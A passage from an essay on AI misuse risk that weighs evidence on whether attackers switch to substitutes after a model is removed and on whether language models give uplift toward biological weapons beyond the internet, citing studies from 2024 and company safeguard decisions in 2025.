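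The evidence on switching is indirect, because none of it follows the same attackers before and after a removal. Bengio and colleagues write that taking a model off hosting platforms is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, while motivated ones can still find copies. The Islamic State had so many drone suppliers that losing one would probably not have stopped it. By contrast, some people who had had access to Photoshop for years started making faked images only when it became easy. Determined attackers probably switch, and casual ones often don't bother. If a substitute takes an extra weekend, removing the original system may therefore do little to hinder an armed group but a lot to hinder a stalker.

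Some evidence on small steps also comes from biology. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 that found language models gave no significant help beyond the internet in getting the information needed for a biological attack. In July 2024 NTIA likewise reported that no current model gave more help than the internet with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

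"Could not rule out" is a weaker finding than "found", and the companies' tests may have differed from the earlier ones. Still, the answer changed within about two years, and the comparison with a fixed baseline, the internet without AI, made the change visible. The change could have come from many small improvements or one large one. Repeating the 2024 studies on each major model released since then, with the same tasks and similar participants, would show which.
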